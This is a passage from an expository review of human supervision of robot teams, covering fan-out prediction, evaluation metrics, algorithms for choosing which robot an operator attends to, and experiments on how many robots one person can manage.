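The simulation was reasonably accurate for the team size that supplied the data, especially for objects collected, and it followed the general trend across the other sizes. It slightly underestimated objects collected and slightly overestimated losses. It became less accurate the further the team size was from the one measured, and its predictions from two-robot data were particularly poor. The model assumed that operators would behave the same way whatever the team size, but they interrupted the robots less in larger teams. Measuring several team sizes would show how this behavior changes,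 though it would require a larger study.

### Predicting changes in the interface and the robots

Crandall and Cummings tested the remedies in a later study with 64 people, assigning 16 to each of four versions of the maze task. Everyone worked with two, four, six and eight robots. One version had no aids. Another suggested two cities on the map, one of which was correct 70–75% of the time. In the third, a robot left idle at its goal for 15 seconds chose its next goal, and robots headed for an exit in the last 45 seconds if the operator didn't intervene. The fourth combined these changes.

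Participants with both aids collected significantly more objects than those with neither. Neither aid alone made a statistically significant difference, although the averages were better. The number of robots lost didn't differ significantly among the versions.

The researchers predicted these results by editing data from the version without aids. For the city aid, they replaced the search times with times from another experiment, which were about five seconds shorter on average. For the more autonomous robots, they replaced idle periods with recorded behavior from just after an operator had set a goal. They also scaled the predictions to correct for the model's errors in the original version.

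All the predictions for the city aid fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed results. This is a fairly lenient test, since groups of 16 produce wide intervals. The researchers had also measured the faster searches beforehand, so the model predicted only how the time saved would affect the team.

The model did worse with robots that chose their own goals. It predicted that losses in small teams would fall slightly, but they rose, though not by a statistically significant amount, and the prediction for two robots fell outside the interval. Crandall and Cummings suggest that operators may have trusted too much in the robots' ability to leave the maze in time, an effect the model didn't include. With both aids, the model predicted too many objects and too few losses at every team size, but all but one prediction fell within the intervals.

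A further test showed a dependence between the classes. When the computer chose which robot the operator would serve, interactions took 1.6 seconds longer, apparently because operators needed more time to understand a robot they hadn't picked. The model didn't account for this increase, so it predicted too many objects. Its predictions fell within the intervals once the researchers entered the longer times, but a designer wouldn't have those times before building the system.

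### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Interaction and waiting times measure what operators do but often don't explain why. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) expanded the three classes of metrics to five: mission effectiveness, automation behavior, human behavior, the mental and physical states that influence it, and collaboration. Workload and situation awareness fall under mental states, and trust in the robots falls under collaboration.

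Measuring *workload* can reveal strain on operators before the team's performance drops. Donmez and colleagues explain that operators with spare capacity can absorb extra work, so their main task suffers only when workload is high. Researchers can ask operators to rate their workload, give them a secondary task, or record signals such as heart rate, eye activity and skin conductance. Ratings are cheap and don't interrupt the mission, but some people report their peak workload and others their average. Skin conductance rises with sweating, but researchers can't use it to tell workload from stress.

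*Situation awareness* helps explain why an operator with free time leaves a robot waiting. Self-ratings measure it poorly because operators may not know what they have missed. Donmez and colleagues cite a study in which about half the participants based their ratings on how much information they had attended to, and the rest on how much they thought they had overlooked. Researchers can test awareness more directly by asking factual questions about the robots, as Xu and colleagues did with drone pilots.

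*Trust* affects whether and how people use a robot's abilities. Pina and colleagues list rating scales for several aspects of trust, and they recommend also measuring causes of distrust, such as unreliable or hard-to-understand automation. In the maze study, a trust rating could have helped test whether overconfidence led to the extra losses. Perkins and colleagues provide a more specific measure by comparing, in seconds, how long a robot can work alone with how long the operator expects it to.

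### The cost of measuring more

Every added metric takes time and money to collect and analyze, and some interfere with the operator's task. Two highly correlated measures may provide little more information than one. Extra measures also increase the risk of a false positive. If researchers compared two equally good designs on 20 independent measures, each at the usual 5% significance level, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. Donmez and colleagues note that multivariate statistics can control this risk, but irrelevant measures may then hide real differences.

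Rare events are also hard to study because an operator may go an entire career without seeing a particular critical failure. A realistic experiment would therefore include too few such failures to analyze. A simulation can present them more often without endangering anyone, but it then no longer shows how well people monitor a system that almost never fails.

Pina and colleagues recommend using at least one metric from each of their five classes. When they reviewed large experiments from their own laboratory at MIT, they found many redundant metrics but too few measures of attention allocation and collaboration, even though the laboratory specialized in supervisory control. They attribute this partly to researchers' preference for popular metrics that are easy to collect.

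The first conference on human-robot interaction, in 2006, included a call for common metrics, but no common set appears to have become standard, and researchers have continued to propose new frameworks. One from the Institute for Defense Analyses divides evaluation into capabilities, interactions and outcomes. *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* adds five metrics of teamwork for groups with several people and several robots. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) offers a common framework for a narrower problem, how robots assess their own proficiency and communicate it to people. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) still calls developing suitable benchmarks a significant challenge, complicated by the need to cover both technical and human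 performance.

Missions have different goals, which makes it harder to find one measure of success for all of them. The number of objects removed from a maze can't measure the success of a surveillance flight, but researchers could measure interaction, neglect and attention in both. Crandall and Cummings expected classes of metrics to transfer between missions more easily than any single measure of success.

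## Choosing which robot to attend to

When several robots need help at the same time, the operator has to choose which to help first. With eight robots in Crandall and Cummings's maze, each robot spent half its time waiting, so an operator who finished one interaction usually had several waiting robots to choose from. Software can make or recommend this choice, but it helps only if it chooses better than the operator would and the operator can follow its choice without losing time.

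### What operators do unaided

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, examined the choices of 16 people who did the maze task with two, four, six and eight robots. With eight robots, participants tended to send in too many and then had to call some back in the last minute, often before those robots had collected anything. Using fewer robots would have avoided much of this, but only three people did so. The researchers compare these mistakes to a 1978 finding by Sheridan and Tulga that operators couldn't work out the best scheduling rules.

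Crandall and colleagues used their simulation of the task to search for the best schedule and find out how much better operators could have done. A schedule ranked robots by their state, such as needing a new goal, a new route or help with an object, and the ranking could change every minute. Robots that were making good progress always came last. The other four states can be ranked in 24 ways, so there are 24<sup>8</sup>, or about 110 billion, possible schedules for eight minutes. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which kept the best two of 35 schedules in each round and replaced the other 33 with altered and recombined versions.

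The best schedule it found sent few robots into the maze in the last three minutes. From the second minute to the fifth, the schedule prioritized tasks that robots couldn't do alone over rerouting. From the sixth minute, it made rerouting a high priority so that every robot in the maze could collect an object and get out. It also prioritized rerouting in the first minute, though the researchers couldn't see why that would help. The simulation predicted that eight-robot teams following this schedule would collect more than one extra object and lose fewer than half as many robots, which would raise their scores by nearly three points.

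In a second study, 12 new participants supervised eight robots. When they chose for themselves, about 50% of their choices matched the computed schedule, which is closer to the 30% for random choices than to a perfect match. But the schedule was the best only in the simulation, and participants who had to follow it didn't score any higher.

### First come, first served or shortest job first

The simplest selection rules queue the robots' requests. First come, first served selects the robot that has waited longest, so it requires only the time of each request. Shortest job first selects the robot with the shortest estimated repair time.

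Suppose robots A, B and C stop and ask for help in that order, just before the operator becomes free. The last two columns show how long each robot stays stopped under the two rules.

| Robot | Repair time | First come, first served | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| B | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| C | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 9 minutes | 22 minutes | 13 minutes |

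The operator works for nine minutes either way, but shortest job first reduces the robots' total lost time by 41%. However, it makes robot A wait longer, and that wait could be much longer than nine minutes if other robots kept making short requests.

Shortest job first also treats a minute of delay as equally costly for every robot. If robot A loses $10 for each minute it is stopped and the others lose $1, shortest job first costs $94 and first come, first served costs $76. To find the cheapest order, a designer can divide each robot's cost per minute by its repair time and rank the robots from the highest result to the lowest. The results are 1.67 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so the operator should start with A.

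If designers know in advance where robots will need help, they can try to prevent the queue from forming. One way is to stagger departures, as Nickerson and Skiena did in simulation, but the best spacing is hard to find. Placing each car as close as possible behind the previous ones doesn't always give the shortest convoy. For cars on different routes, they proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They expected an exhaustive search to be practical for up to about five vehicles. Even a perfect plan can fail if traffic changes the gaps between cars, and where that can happen, they recommended sending the cars one at a time. A simpler option for cars that can stop safely is to pull over before a difficult stretch whenever the operator is busy. *Multi-robot scheduling and path-planning for non-overlapping operator attention* (2018) describes a way to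 plan robots' behavior and paths so that a few operators can assist many robots.

### Robots that decide whether to ask

A queue works only if something detects that a robot needs help. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, considered it plausible that robots could report some of their own faults, such as being unable to move or tilting unsafely. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, say the main advantage is that operators can concentrate on urgent problems and make fewer routine checks. However, a fault the robot doesn't detect never enters the queue, and a robot that always requests help may wait a long time when it could have managed without it.

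In a balking queue, a new arrival can decide not to join. The economist Naor gave the first mathematical model of this choice in 1969. A customer who finds *n* others in the system joins if

*R* − *nC* / μ ≥ 0,

where *R* is the value of being served, *C* is the cost of waiting per unit of time and 1 / μ is the average service time. If help is worth $6, waiting costs $2 a minute and service takes one minute on average, a robot should join when it finds up to three others there and otherwise carry on alone.

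Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, note that this model leaves out what may happen to a robot that doesn't get help. They simulated five boats that monitored water quality at 30 locations. A boat that carried on alone had a 90% chance of failure if its battery was low, 40% if it was entering a dangerous area and 20% if it was about to lose its connection. The operator then had to spend extra time fixing any failure.

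Each boat learned by trial and error when to join the queue. Its inputs were the type of problem, the number of locations it still had to visit and the number of boats already waiting. Its output was to join or balk. The researchers used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-term reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it updates the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

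Here *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the next situation. The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Joining a long queue earned less than joining a short one. Carrying on alone earned a small reward if it succeeded and usually a penalty if it failed.

In tests, the trained boats reduced the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with first come, first served, and also did better than shortest job first. Boats that were given the queue's length earned 56% more reward and waited 40% less on average than boats that weren't.

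These large gains come from a setting that favors balking. Problems arose at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time, and the operator could resolve only 0.27, so a team that always asked for help would nearly overwhelm the operator. The operator was also simulated, and failures only wasted time. The same policy could be dangerous with robots that might injure someone.

### Ranking robots by what attention is worth

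Queues also leave out robots that haven't yet stopped, even when a little help now would prevent a long delay. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing which robot to help as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses which slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", to play. In the restless version, the machines change even when nobody is playing them, just as robots advance or get stuck without the operator's attention.

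The method calculates a number called the Whittle index for each robot and selects the robot with the highest index, provided it is above zero. The calculation uses the probabilities that each robot will complete its current task, get stuck or recover, with and without help, and the penalties assigned to delay and to the operator's assistance.

To define the index, suppose the operator charges a price λ for each step of help. For a single robot, let *P*(λ) be the set of states in which the best plan is to leave it alone at that price. The index of state *x* is

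*w*(*x*) = inf{λ : *x* ∈ *P*(λ)},

the lowest price at which helping is no longer worthwhile. This definition works only if raising the price never makes help worthwhile again, a condition that mathematicians call indexability.

A moving robot can outrank a stopped one, as an invented example shows. Robot D has stopped on a quiet path and loses $1 a minute while stopped. Robot E is still moving, but in one minute it will get stuck in a pothole and start losing $4 a minute unless the operator steers it around the pothole. Each job takes the operator one minute, and both robots have ten minutes of work left. Helping either robot now saves nine minutes of delay, so the index is $9 for D and $36 for E.

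If the operator helps E first, the only loss is the $2 that D costs while it waits and is repaired. An operator who reacts only to stopped robots helps D first and loses $5, because E then gets stuck and needs a minute to get free.

Dahiya and colleagues tested the index policy on simulated delivery robots. With up to four robots and two operators, they could also compute the best possible policy, and the index policy's cost was at most about 13% higher. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, the index policy had the lowest average cost of the policies they could run. The worst policy sent operators only to stopped robots, choosing at random when there were more stopped robots than operators.

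The index is also fast to use. With nine robots, three operators and the indices already calculated, each choice took about two millionths of a second, compared with about a minute for a policy that looked two steps ahead. The mathematical condition is rarely an obstacle, since between 94% and 99.9% of 1,000 random test problems met it, depending on how heavily the researchers weighted future costs.

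Accurate inputs are harder to get. The researchers assumed that the software had every robot's state and all the probabilities. They also let it move an operator to a different robot at each step, without allowing for the time a person needs to understand the new situation.

### Attention that also trains the robots

Human help can also improve the robots. If a fleet shares one learned control program, all the robots can learn from an operator steering one of them out of trouble. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to assign people to robots in such a fleet. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is an earlier method that collects human corrections while a robot works and adds them to its training data.

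At each step, Fleet-DAgger calculates a priority score for every robot from its situation and the current control program. It sends each available person to the unassisted robot with the highest score, but a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. A person who starts helping a robot must stay for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

The researchers' preferred scoring rule serves stopped robots first, then robots for which the control program's choice of action is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. But early in training it leaves stopped robots idle, because a person's time is better spent providing examples than restarting robots that will soon fail again.

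They measured success by the return on human effort. For *M* people and *N* robots, this is the expected value of

(*M* / *N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, the preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It also had the highest return in a test with four real robot arms and two people, but by a small margin. The margin may have been small partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the control program appear uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

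The supervisors in the simulation were algorithms, and the researchers assumed that people always know what is happening and can switch robots instantly. Hoque and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Swamy and colleagues, which models an operator's preferences from the choices they make while supervising four robots, then uses the model to help them supervise 12. Operators may find these recommendations easier to accept, but the model would presumably learn their bad habits too.

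### People directed to particular robots

Lewis and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh tested what they called the attention scheduling hypothesis, that software can direct people to a particular robot without making them less efficient. Participants searched for victims in a simulated office building, using robots that followed set routes. When a robot failed, the participant had to drive it to its next waypoint. Participants also watched small camera pictures and marked on a map any victims they saw.

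In the first experiment, 30 people each completed three 15-minute sessions with six robots. One session had no alarms. In another, an "open queue" listed every failed robot and the participant chose among them. In the third, the display showed only the earliest unresolved failure, and the next one appeared after the participant had dealt with it. All the failures were equally difficult, so the hypothesis predicted that the two alarm displays would work equally well.

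With the open queue, robots waited a total of 933 seconds for participants to respond to failures, compared with 1,120 seconds with the forced queue and 1,210 with no alarms. Only the difference between the open queue and no alarms was statistically significant. Participants with the open queue were also significantly quicker than the others to select a robot that had a victim in view, but the number of victims found and the area searched did not differ significantly.

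In the second experiment, the forced queue was more likely to help. Another 30 people supervised eight robots with four kinds of failure: the robot got stuck, it responded slowly to commands, its camera picture froze, or its position on the map froze. The researchers had measured typical repair times beforehand, so they could direct participants to the shortest job, which in theory should have produced the best results.

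| Average per session | Open queue | Shortest job first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims in view but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Time from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 seconds | 478 seconds | 583 seconds |

Shortest job first did no better than the open queue at resolving failures, where it should have had the clearest advantage. Participants using either forced queue missed fewer victims, possibly because they gave less attention to looking for failed robots. Again, the total number of victims found did not differ significantly.

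Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch tasks less efficiently when they don't choose the next task. An operator who picks a robot has usually looked at it already and has some idea of what to do. If software picks a robot in a distant part of the building, the operator has to find it on the map, match it to a camera picture and work out what went wrong. This would also explain the longer interactions in the maze when the computer chose the robot. Alternatively, participants may have made less use of the queue because it conflicted with what they wanted to do. The experiments can't separate these explanations. In a later analysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues argue that good guidance can fail because its form makes it hard for people to follow.

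The same researchers had first interpreted the second experiment more favorably. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) noted that shortest job first was statistically indistinguishable from the best display on every measure except missed victims, where it came second, and concluded that software could schedule attention effectively. The later account counts the same results against the hypothesis, because shortest job first should have been clearly better. Forcing a good order on operators did them little measurable harm, but the expected benefit did not appear in the data.

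### When the recommendations are wrong

Software can recommend the wrong robot because it misses a fault, reports one that doesn't exist or wrongly estimates the effect of a delay. Suppose the software in the three-robot example estimates that robot A's six-minute repair will take 30 seconds. The shortest-job-first rule would then send the operator to A first, raising the total lost time from 13 minutes to 22. An operator who could see all three robots might notice the mistake, but one who saw only A's alarm couldn't compare A with the others.

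If the software misses a fault, it appears in neither kind of queue. The operator can then find the fault only by watching the map or the cameras, which people may stop doing if they rely on the alarms. Chien, Lewis and colleagues therefore compared the open queue with shortest job first under imperfect automation in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012).

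Small changes can also make a good model inaccurate. Between the two maze studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, and the average time to find a city on the map fell from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues had to correct their model before they could test its predictions. The computed schedule remained the best one they could find, but a larger change in search times would have made a different schedule better.

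### Advising or forcing

The second maze study compared three ways of using the computed schedule. Each of the 12 participants tried all three with eight robots. In manual mode they chose without advice. In guided mode the display highlighted the recommended robots, but participants could choose any robot. In automatic mode they clicked "Next" and the computer selected a robot, though they could temporarily reject one.

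Participants matched the schedule about 50% of the time in manual mode, about 60% in guided mode, and over 95% in automatic mode. Average scores were lowest in automatic mode, but the differences between modes weren't statistically significant. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

Eight people liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least. Many were frustrated when they couldn't select the robot they wanted. Three-quarters didn't think the recommendations were ideal or important, but several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they might otherwise have missed. But participants rated their workload significantly lower in automatic mode.

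The researchers concluded that software should guide operators but leave the final choice to them. Their evidence is mainly that people preferred this approach, since guided mode didn't produce significantly higher scores. Results on frustration also differ between the laboratories. In Pittsburgh, participants reported more frustration with the open queue than with either forced queue, perhaps because they had to keep track of failures while searching for victims.

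A designer could combine the two approaches by recommending one robot while showing the others and why each needs help. The operator could then correct a bad recommendation, but would have more to read before each choice. Lewis and colleagues suggest that forced queues might still work better in more complex situations, where operators find it harder to choose between requests.

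## How many robots people have managed in experiments

Most of the scheduling experiments with human operators used a fixed team of six or eight robots. In other experiments, researchers varied the team size, or gave people more robots than they could use, to find the point at which extra robots stop helping.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, give a range from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. At the low end, Wang, Lewis and Chien report in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* that a Predator drone still needed a crew of three in 2010. At the high end, *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* puts the limit at 16 craft for simple tasks, based on research into air traffic control and remotely piloted vehicles. It says the maximum depends heavily on how complex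 the piloting and the mission are.

Cummings and Mitchell conclude from three earlier simulation studies that one person can control from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending on how autonomous the aircraft are. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper studied levels of automation and the accuracy of decision aids. Dixon, Wickens and Chang compared the predictions of quantitative models with data from people flying several drones. Cummings and Guerlain studied operators who retargeted 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. The upper limit of 12 matches the middle load in the missile study, which suggests that 16 missiles were too many. Retargeting a missile that flies itself is much less work than steering a robot around obstacles, so the limit of 12 is a poor guide to most ground robots.

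### The measured limits

The table covers people who supervised separate vehicles, not swarms of a hundred or more that operators command as a group. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues had people use 4, 8 or 12 robots to look for victims in a simulated disaster. Whetten and colleagues had people find bombs hidden in five buildings, using six robots that could sense explosives.

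| Study | Vehicles | Operator's work | Team sizes | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crandall and Cummings (2007) | Simulated ground robots | Set goals, changed routes, found cities on a map | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 12, mostly students | Objects collected stopped rising at 6; more robots lost with 6 and 8 than with 2 and 4 |
| Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* | Simulated ground robots | The same task, without aids | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 16 | Best score with 4 to 6; apparently lower with 8 |
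| Lee and colleagues | Simulated search robots | Set routes, aimed cameras, found victims | 4, 8, 12 | A separate group for each version of the task | Performance rose from 4 to 8 and fell from 8 to 12 |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated search robots | Set waypoints, freed stuck robots, marked victims | 24, shared by two people | 30, in 15 pairs | About half the robots got one set of waypoints or none |
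| Whetten and colleagues | Simulated bomb-finding robots | Set paths or drove by hand, marked bombs | 6 | 8 working alone | 3.47 robots active on average |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Simulated attack aircraft | Changed plans, armed and fired weapons, answered questions | 4 | 12, nine of them with flying experience | With one of the four displays, operators weren't effectively controlling all four |
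| Xu and colleagues | Simulated inspection drones | Supervised a building inspection | 5, 10, 15 | 6 experienced drone pilots | Output still rising at 15, while knowledge of the drones' status fell |

Only four of these experiments could have found a peak or a plateau, because the others tested a single team size.

### Navigation or visual search

An operator searching a building with several robots has to send them to new areas and look for victims in their camera images. Lee and colleagues separated these jobs to see how team size affected each one. Some participants did both jobs. Others only explored, directing the robots to cover as wide an area as possible. The rest only searched for victims, controlling cameras on robots that followed predetermined paths. The researchers chose paths similar to those taken in the other versions of the task, so that all participants would see roughly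 similar places.

People who did the whole task did better with eight robots than with four or 12. Performance per robot fell and workload rose as the team grew. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) compared the same three versions of the task. With 12 robots, people who did the whole task found only half as many victims as those who only searched, but explored about as much ground as those who only explored.

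The researchers concluded that navigation was the limiting task and the best candidate for automation. People who no longer had to look for victims had more time for navigation, but they didn't cover noticeably more ground. This suggests that people doing the whole task were already spending nearly as much time on navigation as was useful, and searching in whatever time was left. But the robots' speed or the size of the building could also have limited how much ground they covered.

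The later experiment with 24 robots makes such a cap less likely. It used the same robots and environment, and each pair of people shared the fleet for 25 minutes. Half of the 30 pairs set waypoints by hand. The other half had robots that chose their own paths, favoring places still uncertain on the shared map and avoiding places where a nearby robot planned to go. These pairs drove a robot only when it got stuck.

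| Average per pair | Waypoints set by hand | Automatic path planning |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored | 639 square meters | 730 square meters |
| Victims that left a camera's view unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 18.6 seconds | 31.4 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant. The path planner covered 14% more ground than people setting waypoints by hand, so those people had not reached the most that the robots could explore. On average, they gave 7.66 robots only one set of waypoints and gave 4.26 none. Each person nominally had 12 robots but kept redirecting only about six.

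Automatic planning also created more work for the person watching the cameras. The robots moved almost constantly, and many more victims passed through a camera's view without anyone marking them. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra victims found entirely to the larger area, because the number found per square meter did not differ significantly. But the number found rose by 29%, twice the percentage increase in area, so the larger area may not fully explain the difference.

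Other Pittsburgh experiments broadly fit this account. In *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning*, Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues (2010) found that automatic planning significantly improved overall performance but did not significantly reduce workload. In *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* by Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009), people with 4, 8 or 12 robots found as many victims using still panoramas as they did using live video. If looking at pictures had been the main limit, changing how people viewed them should have been more likely to affect the result.

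The three papers on these team sizes probably share much of their data, so they provide less independent support than three separate studies would. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) had already reported the rise from four to eight robots and the fall from eight to 12, in almost the same words as the 2009 paper.

Two of them suggest a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control, and *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) describes people setting waypoints for 12 as "at or over their limits". But tests with 4, 8 and 12 robots can't locate the limit that precisely. If performance rises to a single peak and then falls, and 8 is the best of the three, the peak could be anywhere from 5 to 11 robots.

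### Four aircraft that fly themselves

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, navigation was automated. The aircraft assessed the damage after each attack if the operator had scheduled an assessment. Operators changed a route only when something unexpected happened, by dragging a waypoint or editing the plan. They also had to arm and fire each weapon during a set period, except with the "superactive" display, which automated the weapons.

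The researchers expected more automation to reduce the time operators needed to solve each problem (the interaction wait), and it generally did. Interaction waits were similar for the two most automated displays but differed from those for the two simpler ones. The researchers also expected the superactive display to eliminate waits caused by lost awareness for planned events, but not for unexpected ones.

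Automating the weapons removed only some of the delay because it could prevent only some of the typical lapses. Some participants forgot to fire on a target and left an aircraft circling, which the superactive display could prevent. Others let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it. Redirecting it required someone to notice that the original route was no longer safe.

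The people who set routes by hand for 12 search robots had too many routes to set, so faster commands would help them. The people supervising four aircraft often had time to act but didn't notice that they needed to. They would benefit more from a display that revealed unexpected problems, as long as it didn't distract them the way the active display's schedule recommendations did.

This experiment tested only teams of four aircraft, so it doesn't establish the maximum number of highly automated aircraft one operator can supervise. It shows that a small team can be too large when the display is unsuitable, though only three people used each display.

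### Why the limits differ

How closely operators had to control each robot explains much of the range. Whetten and colleagues' bomb-finding robots could plan a route to a chosen spot but could not search for a bomb once there. A color gradient showed how close they were to one, and most participants drove them by hand from there. In a harder version of the task, participants also had eight mine-sweeping robots, which generally needed much less input because each swept an area the operator had outlined. At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues point out that steering two robots that push a box together can occupy an operator completely, because each push may require a correction from the other robot.

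How often problems occur matters as much as how the operator handles them. In Cummings and Mitchell's harder session, four aircraft produced 13 events that required replanning. At the easier session's rate, seven aircraft would produce about 12. If replanning were the operator's only work, the same person could handle almost twice as many aircraft on a quiet mission. Both queue waits and waits from lost awareness were also significantly longer in the harder session. For this reason, the researchers warned against applying their results to other settings.

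Researchers also judged the limit by different standards. Crandall and Cummings's first maze study supports a limit of six robots if judged by objects collected, but four if judged by robots lost. Breslow and colleagues judged overload by the damage drones took while crossing hazards. Whetten and colleagues counted active robots, which is a poor measure of results. Their participants working alone kept 3.47 robots active but found only 5 of the 12 bombs in 20 minutes. In the Pittsburgh experiment, performance per robot was already lower with eight robots than with four, although the team as a whole did better.

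Training was shortest for the bomb search, at about 20 to 30 minutes, and longest for the aircraft, at 90 to 120 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell also required participants to pass a practice mission with no more than two replanning or targeting mistakes. The six pilots in Xu and colleagues' study already had experience with drones, and their output was still rising at 15 drones. Their drones and task also differed from those in the other experiments, so that result can't be attributed to experience alone. These experiments compared team sizes, displays and kinds of automation, not amounts of training, so they can't show how many more robots an expert could handle.

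The consequences of a mistake affect how many robots one operator is allowed to supervise. A participant in the bomb search lost points if a robot blew up. Losing a real aircraft is far more serious, and an employer may want an operator to have time to spare in case two aircraft need help at once. The Predator's crew of three reflects how the aircraft worked, how its owners divided the jobs, and perhaps how much risk they would accept, so it isn't evidence of the most one person could manage.

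### Measured limits and the equations

Few of these experiments allow a direct test of the fan-out equation, because most did not report both neglect time and interaction time. The first maze study reported both, and its average times give a predicted fan-out of 2.2 from the two-robot sessions and 4.3 from the eight-robot sessions. A designer who had measured only two robots would therefore have chosen a team about half the right size.

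Cummings and Mitchell's revised formula predicts that people with the active display could handle fewer than four aircraft, and they did struggle with four. But the wait times in the formula came from those same sessions, so this agreement describes the overload more than it tests the formula. A proper test would use measurements from one group to predict the number of aircraft at which another group would start to fail.

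In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis report that performance per robot falls smoothly as the team grows, with no sudden drop at the fan-out limit. Xu and colleagues' results have the same pattern. Their pilots inspected about 40 points per drone with 5 drones, 38 with 10 and 32 with 15. The simple equation doesn't predict this gradual decline, because it assumes that robots need attention at regular intervals. If they did, each robot should perform equally well until the team reached the limit.

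Sycara and Lewis explain the smooth decline by assuming that the operator's minimum acceptable performance changes with workload, whereas the simple model treats it as fixed. With time to spare, an operator may work with a robot until it is doing better than it has to. When busy, the same operator may leave it alone for longer than usual and accept worse performance. An employer who needs a fixed standard has to impose it, because the operator may gradually lower it as the team of robots grows.

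None of this explains why the Pittsburgh operators did worse with 12 robots than with eight, since they could have matched their earlier result by leaving four robots idle. The extra robots must have done some harm. The comparison of tasks suggests that directing four more robots may have left operators less time to look at the cameras. The fan-out equation has no term for this loss.

### Simulators, novices and short sessions

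All the experiments in the table used simulated vehicles. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which robots in their simulator behaved much like the real robots they were modeled on, and in which the simulator's camera images had features similar to those of real video. These studies support using the simulator to study robots and displays, but they don't show that people would take the same risks if a mistake could destroy a machine or leave a victim undiscovered.

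Most participants were also new to the work. The 60 people who shared the 24 search robots had never controlled a robot before and had 30 minutes of training. None of Cummings and Mitchell's participants had operated a drone on a real mission, although nine had flown aircraft, for an average of 120 hours. Experienced operators might manage more vehicles because they recognize problems faster. But they might choose to manage fewer if experience has taught them what can go wrong.

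Short sessions distort the workload in another way. The maze task lasted eight minutes, and the search and aircraft missions lasted 25 to 30. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real time to fit a strike lasting several hours into half an hour. The faster pace leaves operators less time to solve each problem, so the experiment may underestimate how many aircraft a person could handle in real time. But it also removes the long quiet periods in which an operator may stop paying attention, which could make the estimate too high.

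Emergencies were also too frequent to surprise participants in the aircraft missions, who could expect another problem within a few minutes. Where failures are rare, a larger team of robots has more failures overall, which may keep the operator more alert but leave less time for each failure. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and argue that systems which adapt and delegate tasks are harder to supervise. They did not assess how to show that people can supervise such systems, partly because that requires human-subjects methods outside their review. They also point out that operators' reliance on a system can be calibrated only against a defined level of performance. Researchers in the older experiments could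 measure that level because the vehicles' abilities stayed the same within each condition. If an update makes a vehicle need help twice as often, or fail in ways its operator hasn't seen before, someone has to measure again how many vehicles one operator can supervise.

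## Commanding a group of robots as one unit

Most measured limits lie between about 4 and 12 robots and come from people who instructed each robot separately. The fan-out equation does not cover robots that depend on one another. An operator may manage fewer of these, because an instruction to one can create work with the rest. The equation also does not cover groups that can be commanded with a single instruction, which may let one operator manage a hundred robots or more.

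### Coordination demand

In the box-pushing task from the previous section, the two robots depend on each other, so the operator can't leave either one alone for as long as it could run by itself.

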